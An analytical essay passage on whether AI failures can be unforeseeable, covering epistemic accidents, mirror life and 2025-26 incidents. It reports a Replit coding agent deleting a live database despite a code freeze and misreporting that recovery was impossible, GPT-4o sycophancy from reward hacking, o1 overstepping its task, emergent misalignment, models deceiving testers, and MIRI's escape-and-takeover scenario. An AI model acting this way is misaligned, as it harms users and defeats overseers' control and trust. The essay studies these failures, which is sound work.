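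John Downer, who studies technological failure at the University of Bristol, used this case to introduce the "epistemic accident" in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) defines it as a failure caused by a wrong design assumption that experts had logically consistent grounds for holding beforehand. Downer argues that such accidents must exist because testers can control only some of the potentially infinite factors that might affect a test, and have to assume that the rest do not matter. If the designers made the same assumption, the test will not reveal the flaw. He has also called these failures "rational accidents", partly because it is rational to expect them, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

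One of Downer's examples would have come closer to Type-0 than any plane crash. In the 1990s a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon then added the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil where wheat was growing, and the wheat died within two weeks. One of the researchers, Elaine Ingham, told a New Zealand commission in 2001 that American regulators had approved field trials after testing the bacterium only in sterile soil, where it had no other microbes to affect. She thought the bacterium might have spread around the world and ruined crops.

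Other scientists attacked Ingham's evidence. She withdrew the claim about formal approval and admitted that her fears went beyond what she had observed. The death of a wheat plant in a pot does not show that worldwide famine was the default outcome. But Downer thinks it at least plausible that routine safety tests could have let through something disastrous, and he finds it hard to say who would have been at fault, since everybody would have followed the proper procedure. That is close to Bostrom's picture of responsible people applying ordinary scrutiny.

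In an epistemic accident, the false belief must have been reasonable, so ignorance alone is not enough. A developer who never looked for a hazard might be just as ignorant as one who looked carefully and missed it, but only the second could have an epistemic accident. The belief also has to stay reasonable. Downer counts the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 as at least partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed them. He concedes that this classification is less convincing if the operators should have rebuilt the defences as the science improved.

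AI developers could make the same sort of mistake if they trained a model to behave well in certain situations and then tested it in similar ones. If the model had learned to recognise those situations, the training and the test would fail for the same reason. But developers already know about this danger, so a catastrophe of exactly this kind would have a weak claim to be epistemic. Downer would not count a repeat, such as another altered bacterium destroying crops because regulators had again left out the soil microbes.

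### Warnings that nobody put together

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied the reports of British official inquiries and found that a disaster usually followed a long "incubation period", in which events that contradicted the official view of what was safe piled up without anybody seeing what they meant together. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, most of them children. Tips in the area had slid before, and residents had complained about this one, but the people who knew this did not decide where to put the waste.

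In *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, Shields describes a similar pattern before two NASA disasters. Each decision seemed routine when managers made it, and the signals that might have changed their minds were weak or missing.

Downer and Turner would probably disagree about how much an inquiry's discoveries prove. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* largely on engineers who had come to treat the odd behaviour of a rubber seal as normal. Downer thinks her evidence also supports another reading, that complicated machines constantly depart from predictions in small ways and nobody could have been sure beforehand which departure mattered. If an organisation records a thousand odd results in a year and one of them precedes a disaster, the inquiry will find that one, but an engineer who had treated every odd result as an emergency would have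 raised 999 false alarms.

*Challenger* is an awkward example for this argument, because at least one warning stood out to some engineers, who advised against the launch. But it is fair to say in general that the existence of a warning does not show that a reasonable person would have acted on it.

Turner's finding suggests that true Type-0 events should be rare, since somebody usually knows something about the hazard. It may apply less to a new technology, because the first machine of its kind could cause a disaster before any warnings appeared. The coal industry, by contrast, had been piling up waste for generations before Aberfan, so warnings had time to accumulate.

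### Mirror bacteria before and after the warning

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would do the reverse.

Some biologists were keen to make mirror organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* cites the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, who thought that mirror organisms would not interact with the rest of life, so scientists could experiment on them safely and industry could use them without worrying about infections. According to BBC Science Focus, the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*,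 quoting USA Today, reports that Kate Adamala's laboratory had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell when questions from biosecurity experts began to alarm her and her colleagues.

For a while, concerned scientists discussed the danger mostly in small private meetings. On 12 December 2024, 38 of them publicly called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. The 38 included Adamala and two Nobel laureates.

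They warned that mirror organisms could be dangerous for the same reason the enthusiasts had thought them safe, which was that ordinary life could not interact with them. *Microbial Primer* explains that the mismatch in handedness would shield mirror bacteria from predators and make them hard for immune systems to detect. The body's first line of defence recognises microbes by molecules that nearly all have a handedness, and the white blood cells that engulf bacteria depend on similar matches.

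Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve for lack of mirror food. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist Deepa Agashe pointed to photoautotrophs, bacteria that live on light and carbon dioxide. Neither light nor carbon dioxide has a handedness that would put a mirror version at a disadvantage.

The enthusiasts knew the crucial fact about mirror life all along but drew the wrong conclusion. In that sense, people had considered the hazard and dismissed it. The case also partly fits Turner's pattern, because the missing knowledge lay in other disciplines. The Scientist reports that the excitement faded as synthetic biologists talked to scientists outside their field.

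Suppose that a laboratory had made mirror bacteria in 2019 and some had escaped. If the warning is right, this would have been an unseen risk and a good candidate for Type-0. Respectable scientists would have gone ahead with public money and ordinary scrutiny, and an agreement between laboratories would not have stopped them, since they all thought the work was safe. If the same organism escaped in 2040, it would be a foreseen accident. Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the technical report, had such an accident in mind when he told the American immunologists' association how devastating it could be if mirror bacteria "were created and unintentionally got out of control" (AAI, 2025).

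The ignorance criterion therefore sorts events by when they happen and who is involved, rather than sorting technologies. Nobody can give a current example of a hazard that no one has thought of, because describing it would require thinking of it. People can only suspect that AI has such hazards, or find out afterwards that it did.

By late 2026 the danger of mirror life was well known, but scientists had not settled what to do about it:

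- A statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California held that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) noted in February that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, although BBC Science Focus knew of no group still working on a complete organism.
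- The United States Government (2026) adopted a policy in July against funding the riskiest research in the life sciences. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the policy, reports that it covers mirror life, but that no government has formally outlawed such research and that scientists are divided.
- Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, put the creation of mirror life perhaps ten to thirty years away.

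A hazard can be known but still uncertain. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* describes the behaviour of these bacteria in laboratories and clinics as still uncertain, and according to *Microbial Primer*, some immune defences might keep working. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on a symposium in Japan where one speaker presented estimates of the economic benefits of making mirror life and others covered the risks.

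The hazard could therefore become hidden again. Scientists might study the question for ten years, conclude in good faith that a weakened mirror bacterium was harmless, and be wrong. Despite having read every warning, they would be in the same position as the physicists in Bostrom's strangelet scenario.

### Whose ignorance counts?

A laboratory that made mirror bacteria in 2040 might not have read the literature. Under the note on degrees of foresight, this could still have many features of an unseen risk, because the people doing the work did not know of the danger. But it would be strange to call the risk hidden when a few minutes of searching would have found it. Bostrom's definition avoids this result, because a laboratory that skipped the search would not have given the project ordinary scrutiny.

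The sensible rule for Type-0 is to ask what the people who could have stopped the project would have known after a reasonable effort to find out. A junior engineer's private doubts would not make a risk known to a company, unless the company had made such doubts hard to report. In that case its leaders would be to blame for their ignorance, as would a chief executive who chose not to read the test results.

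This rule makes the criterion fairer but harder to apply. An investigator can often find out from emails whether a manager knew about a hazard. Deciding whether the manager should have known requires judging how much care was reasonable, so applying the ignorance criterion involves judging negligence.

### What if the AI knew?

DeepMind separates misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI knew that it was causing harm. This sounds like the ignorance criterion, but the developers and the AI can each know or not know about a hazard, which gives four combinations:

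| | The developers knew of the hazard | The developers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI knew** | They release a model after catching it deceiving its testers (misalignment, foreseen accident) | A model conceals a harmful aim that nobody suspects (misalignment, unseen risk) |
| **The AI did not know** | They let an AI make medical decisions from digital records, aware that staff pass on vital facts by word of mouth (mistake, foreseen accident) | An AI designs a useful compound with a ruinous property that nobody suspects (mistake, unseen risk) |

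The two criteria are therefore independent. An investigator who learned that misalignment caused a catastrophe would still not know whether the developers had foreseen it.

DeepMind also uses "know" much more broadly than usual. A system knows about a harm if the cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that unfairly rejects loan applications from minority groups. This counts as misalignment even if the model cannot explain what it is doing, because part of the model responds to the applicant's group. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to somebody at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the cause of the harm lies outside the system.

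On this definition, the developers' ignorance of a misaligned system is a bit like the coal board's ignorance at Aberfan, because the information exists but has not reached the people who decide. The DeepMind team therefore argues that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew and always judged its outputs correctly, but the team does not know whether this will work in practice. A hidden aim might be at least as hard to find in a large model as an unknown property of aluminium was in a wing or fuselage. Still, developers know where to look for it, which they would not if the hazard were somewhere in the outside world.

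The closest thing to a Type-0 event in DeepMind's scheme is a mistake. The team cite Bostrom's 2019 paper in suggesting that an AI doing scientific research might invent something catastrophic without realising it. Their example is mirror life, which they say an AI might have developed in ignorance if scientists had not already warned about it. Now that they have, making mirror bacteria would probably count as misalignment if the model had learned about the danger from its training data, because it could in principle have predicted the harm.

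DeepMind sets mistakes aside because it considers them much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. It expects ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them, for example by having a separate system check whether an AI's actions are safe. That is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers know what an overload looks like. But a checker based on the scientific views of 2019 might well have approved a proposal to make mirror bacteria, with their supposed inability to interact with other life counted as a safety feature.

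## Were the AI failures seen so far unforeseen?

Most of the best-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026 came from hazards that were already suspected, whereas an escape of mirror bacteria in 2019 would have come from an unsuspected one. Researchers had described the general kind of failure years earlier, and in some cases the company involved had a more specific warning. The clearest exception is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing starts to behave badly in general. Researchers found it in experiments, not in an accident.

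### Five predictions from 2016

Amodei and colleagues did not present their 2016 paper as a forecast. They listed five problems that researchers could start on, and expected these to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy and began to control things directly. Still, one can read the list as a prediction that systems in real use would fail in these ways. By late 2026 four of the five had at least a rough match:

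- **Negative side effects:** a system damages something that its objective leaves out, such as the vase in the cleaning robot's path. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's database.
- **Reward hacking:** a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that had become too eager to please.
- **Scalable oversight:** checking what the designers really want is too expensive to do often, so the system has to learn from limited or cheaper signals. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep phones, and it can't ask about every object. The GPT-4o update fits here too, because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.
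- **Safe exploration:** a system does something dangerous while trying things out. There is no well-known case in a deployed product, perhaps because companies usually do most of this trial and error before release.
- **Distributional shift:** a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones.

This is a good record, but the categories are so broad that most failures of a learning system would fit one of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five categories to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not address well. An engineer who knew only that "distributional shift" was a danger would not have known to test a car on a closed slip road. To judge how much people foresaw, we need to know whether anyone predicted the specific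 form of the failure, and whether someone who could have prevented it overruled a warning.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

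The cause lay in the training, in which OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This signal and other changes had each looked like an improvement on their own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

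OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure, and not only because of the 2016 paper. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines on model behavior explicitly discouraged it. But the company did not know that this update had made the problem much worse. Its pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on related matters, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

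OpenAI had a vague warning before launch. Some expert testers said that the new model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly named sycophancy. But the standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions. The company decided to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI could not tell what to fix from testers' feeling that something was slightly off, and testers may have had similar feelings about updates that turned out fine. It would therefore be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a clear warning.

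But the A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' impressions. Users will probably like a model that has learned to please them, so their approval could not show that the model was safe from sycophancy. The training and the test shared a flaw, as happened with the Aloha Airlines fuselage. But the aircraft's designers would have needed years of exposure to salty air to discover their mistake, while OpenAI could have found its own by writing a test for sycophancy, which it was already discussing. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

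OpenAI was more clearly ignorant of how its customers used ChatGPT. It wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous when somebody asks whether to stop seeing their family than when they ask about a spreadsheet, where it does little damage.

### A coding agent that deleted a database

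Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent then deleted his production database, which held his live data. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

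The agent also made up data. Vanlightly recounts that it wrongly told Lemkin he could not undo the deletion, but that he tried anyway and got everything back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that reversed database changes.

The case fits the 2016 list less neatly than it first appears to. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that an agent might damage things, such as a vase, that nobody had thought to mention in its objective. Lemkin's agent instead disregarded a plain instruction to leave something alone.

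Ignorance of the hazard explains very little here. Lemkin had foreseen unwanted changes and forbidden them. Software engineers have known for decades that a careless colleague can wipe a live database, so they commonly keep development work away from it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, seems to have agreed. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not say it was unforeseeable. The system lacked a barrier that would hold even if the agent disregarded its instructions.

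In this case the agent, rather than a human, overruled a warning. It probably "knew" that it was causing harm, in Google DeepMind's broad sense, since the prohibition was part of its instructions. It wrote afterwards that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and had violated Lemkin's trust. This statement is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the system, because the same agent had just been wrong about whether he could recover his data.

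A few days later, Vanlightly came across a second case, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted the files of a user who was experimenting with it. By then, anybody who followed AI news had heard of the hazard.

### Driverless cars in construction zones

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had the most specific warning of all. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, reports that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes.

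Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the second half of June, it updated their software so that they would recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

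The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, on a different freeway, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

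California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents in May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but stopped freeway rides in every city and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

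Distributional shift accounts for only part of this. In some cases the software may have failed to recognise a construction zone. But Waymo's report on the spring incidents also says that the system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If a car detects the cones but drives between them because its software gives too much weight to another hazard, the failure is closer to a badly specified objective.

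The November failures were foreseen, since Waymo had described almost the same failure to a federal regulator four months earlier. Its mistake was believing it had fixed the problem, or at least fixed it well enough to return to the freeway. That is a minor version of the physicists' mistake in Bostrom's strangelet scenario. Unlike Uber's engineers, who had switched off their car's emergency brake, Waymo restricted its cars each time and returned them only after making changes. Arguably, though, it should have asked for stronger evidence after 13 incursions in the spring. California now requires proof that the system can handle construction zones before it lifts the ban.

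Something similar may have happened with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped bus on 22 September 2025, then passed it before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo released new software that November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

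Other Waymo failures were harder to predict in detail. In one, a car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. An engineer could easily have listed "police directing traffic" as a hazard without thinking of that sequence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an unoccupied car that came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The hazards in these cases were familiar, and the ignorance was mostly about how the software would respond to them.

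### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is different, because the hazard itself seems to have surprised AI safety researchers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code with security holes.

The training worked. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the journal article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did. The researchers then asked both models questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model replied that AI should enslave humanity. On other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

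The effect also appeared in another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia's English release. Other researchers have since produced it without any code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

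In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported rates of misaligned answers for models fine-tuned in those three subjects. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its training subject eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial one 34.5 per cent and the sports one 27.3 per cent. These figures should not be ranked against the 20 per cent for GPT-4o, because the questions were different. The choice of questions matters a good deal because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven from one question to another.

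According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, meaning one whose design was fixed in advance. The website is a second-hand source, and such a survey can only show what most experts expected, so somebody else may have guessed correctly. But if the account is right, the survey is much better evidence of ignorance than a company's word after an accident, because the experts made their predictions before they knew the result.

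Intelligibberish also describes a possible explanation. Different fine-tuning runs seem to settle on the same internal representation of general bad behaviour. A model that adopts it is more stable and fits the training examples better than one that learns to misbehave only in a narrow subject such as security, so general misbehaviour may be easier to learn. Nature Asia's release is more cautious, saying it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

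Calling this distributional shift stretches the category too far to be useful, even though the model misbehaves on questions unlike its training examples. Someone who worried about distributional shift in 2016 would have expected a model trained on code to give confused answers about philosophy, not hostile ones.

Ordinary safety checks might also have missed it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that a model with this problem is different from a jailbroken one, whose user has tricked it into dropping its restrictions. The misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Suppose that in 2024 a company had fine-tuned a model on a large collection of code without noticing how much of it was insecure, checked that the model still refused to help criminals, and released it. The check would have been a reasonable test for a known danger, but it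 would have missed the misalignment. This was an unseen risk in 2024, although the same accident would be foreseen today.

Researchers can now predict some of the details. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity in response to the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The hazard surprised experts in early 2025, but by mid-2026 researchers could partly measure it in advance.

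There are good reasons not to treat emergent misalignment as a small Type-0 event. The researchers made the models bad on purpose, and nobody was relying on them. People would also probably soon notice if a model in public use gave alarming answers to a fifth of certain questions. A rarer version, or one that appeared only in situations testers seldom try, would be more worrying.

### Are AI errors consistent or erratic?

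Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a capable AI system fails by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. The answer affects what people can foresee, because only consistent errors become predictable once somebody has found them.

They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

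error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that the attempts have in common, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. A model with a total error of 10 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 40 per cent. A better model with a total error of 2 and a variance of 1.6 has an incoherence of 80 per cent, although its bias and variance are both lower.

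Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs, and questions about risky AI behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the long ones were still more erratic than the short ones, though about as accurate.

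The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became more erratic or stayed about the same. The trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

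The team concluded that future AI might sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that it was less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces variance, but that does not help much when an agent acts in the world. The agent often cannot undo an action and try again, although in Lemkin's case the database luckily had a rollback.

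*The Hot Mess of AI* drew strong criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting, and that the paper switches between that definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. A person can be very good at carrying out long plans and still make varied mistakes on the rare occasions a plan fails. Few people would call that person incoherent, or be reassured if the plans were hostile. The team accepted some of the criticism and revised its blog summary to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors.

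In the experiment with long and short attempts, some of the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to reach more answers plausibly than a short one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their findings. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they did not think the models' learned goals differed meaningfully from what people wanted. The team worries that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias would come to dominate as models improve. GPT-4o's sycophancy, which reached millions of people, was that kind of failure, because OpenAI had partly rewarded the model for pleasing users.

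Waymo's incursions also look fairly consistent. Seven cars with similar software made the same sort of mistake in the same area on the same day. If seven human drivers had approached those cones, one might have gone through, but the others would probably have noticed. Copies of a system tend to share its blind spots, so adding copies does not add independent judgement.

If most failures of capable AI are erratic, they should be foreseeable in the way that factory injuries are. Nobody could predict what would go wrong on a particular day, but repeated use would show how often something did, and small accidents would usually come before large ones. A consistent error in a situation nobody has tested could stay hidden much longer, which makes it closer to a Type-0 hazard. The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* were not designed to find such errors.

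### Gaps in the record

None of these failures came close to civilizational devastation. Lemkin recovered his data, OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Waymo reported no injuries from the closed lanes. The people responsible could find out what had gone wrong and try again, which Waymo did more than once. There is no comparable record of large AI catastrophes to show whether their causes would be as familiar.

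The cases also come from organisations that had reasons to explain their failures. American rules obliged Waymo to file recall reports, and OpenAI chose to publish a long account of its mistake. Such accounts make a failure look more foreseeable because they collect warnings that nobody had put together at the time. A company that published nothing might appear to have been taken by surprise even if its staff had known about the problem for months.

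Incident databases can contain errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor that uses AI to write its summaries, wrongly says that the deletion caused "permanent data loss". Incident databases also leave out the occasions when nothing happened. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and nobody could check that by counting its recalls.

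An incident database can record only failures that somebody has noticed, so it misses faults that have not yet caused visible harm. If a Type-0 catastrophe had already happened, there might be nobody left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same bias in arguments from the Earth's survival. Most recorded AI failures were of a familiar kind, but this is therefore weak evidence that the next serious one will be. For example, emergent misalignment would not have appeared in any incident database in 2024, although GPT-4o was already in public use and would have shown it after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

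## Does inherent destructiveness mark out AI accidents?

Intent and ignorance are facts about people, and investigators usually have to reconstruct them after something has gone wrong. Destructiveness looks more like a fact about the technology, so people could in principle establish it in advance.

Inherent destructiveness can mean that disaster is the default outcome of a technology, as in Bostrom's definition of Type-0, or that accidents are unavoidable because of how the parts of a system fit together, even if few of those accidents are disasters. Both ideas are useful for thinking about AI, but neither sets AI accidents apart as a class. How destructive an AI system is depends on how developers build it, how carefully they test it and what they connect it to.

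### The argument that disaster is the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the first form. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. "The default outcome is lethal", they write. In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

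Their argument has five main premises:

1. Developers can build AI far more capable than any human.
2. Such a system will pursue goals persistently.
3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers wanted.
4. Those goals will give it reasons to do things that kill people.
5. People will not be able to stop it.

For the first, MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AI could speed up research on AI. Vold and Harris discuss possible obstacles in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). Yoshua Bengio once speculated that all forms of intelligence may run into a "wall of complexity", and the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that further improvements might not be worth the resources they required. But a wall would help only if it were close to the human level. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If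 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" could beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work without rest.

The second premise does not require an AI to have feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, defends its pieces and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, so it behaves as if it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks will produce the same persistence. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into computer systems to retrieve files, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which leaves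 open how much of it would make a system dangerous.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI model gives good answers, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can work out from those numbers how the model will behave in every situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which led humans to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly end up with a goal that coincided with winning approval during training but diverged from it later.

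Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He also thinks AI systems might help with the research needed to align their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust. That may be true of an AI that solved the whole problem alone, but Kraus is right that it is hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help and still safe to use.

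MIRI is also pessimistic because developers can only test a system in situations where it has no real chance of taking over. A system with bad goals could behave well until it had that chance. Kraus answers that this argument assumes a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to end the world. If capabilities grow gradually, lessons from each generation might carry over to the next.

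The fourth premise is that an AI with the wrong goals would not need to hate people to harm them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, and an AI that covered the planet with machinery might make it too hot to live on. Some economists suggest that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

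Vold and Harris, who discuss this argument under the heading of accidental risk, set it out more formally. They draw on two of Bostrom's theses: that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, and that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals. They conclude only that it is *possible* to build AI that poses an existential threat. Showing that this is the "default" would also require an estimate of how often the systems that developers actually build would pose such a threat. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be bad for humans, much as most lottery tickets lose. But training selects among possible goals, however imperfectly, rather than drawing them at random, so the proportion that are bad does not determine how likely developers are to build a system with bad goals.

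On the fifth premise, Kraus distinguishes intelligence from power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks the story also shows where people could stop Sable. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could monitor expensive ones for signs of plotting. He finds it implausible that a world with AI this advanced would have no meaningful regulation, and that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the pandemic. MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work.

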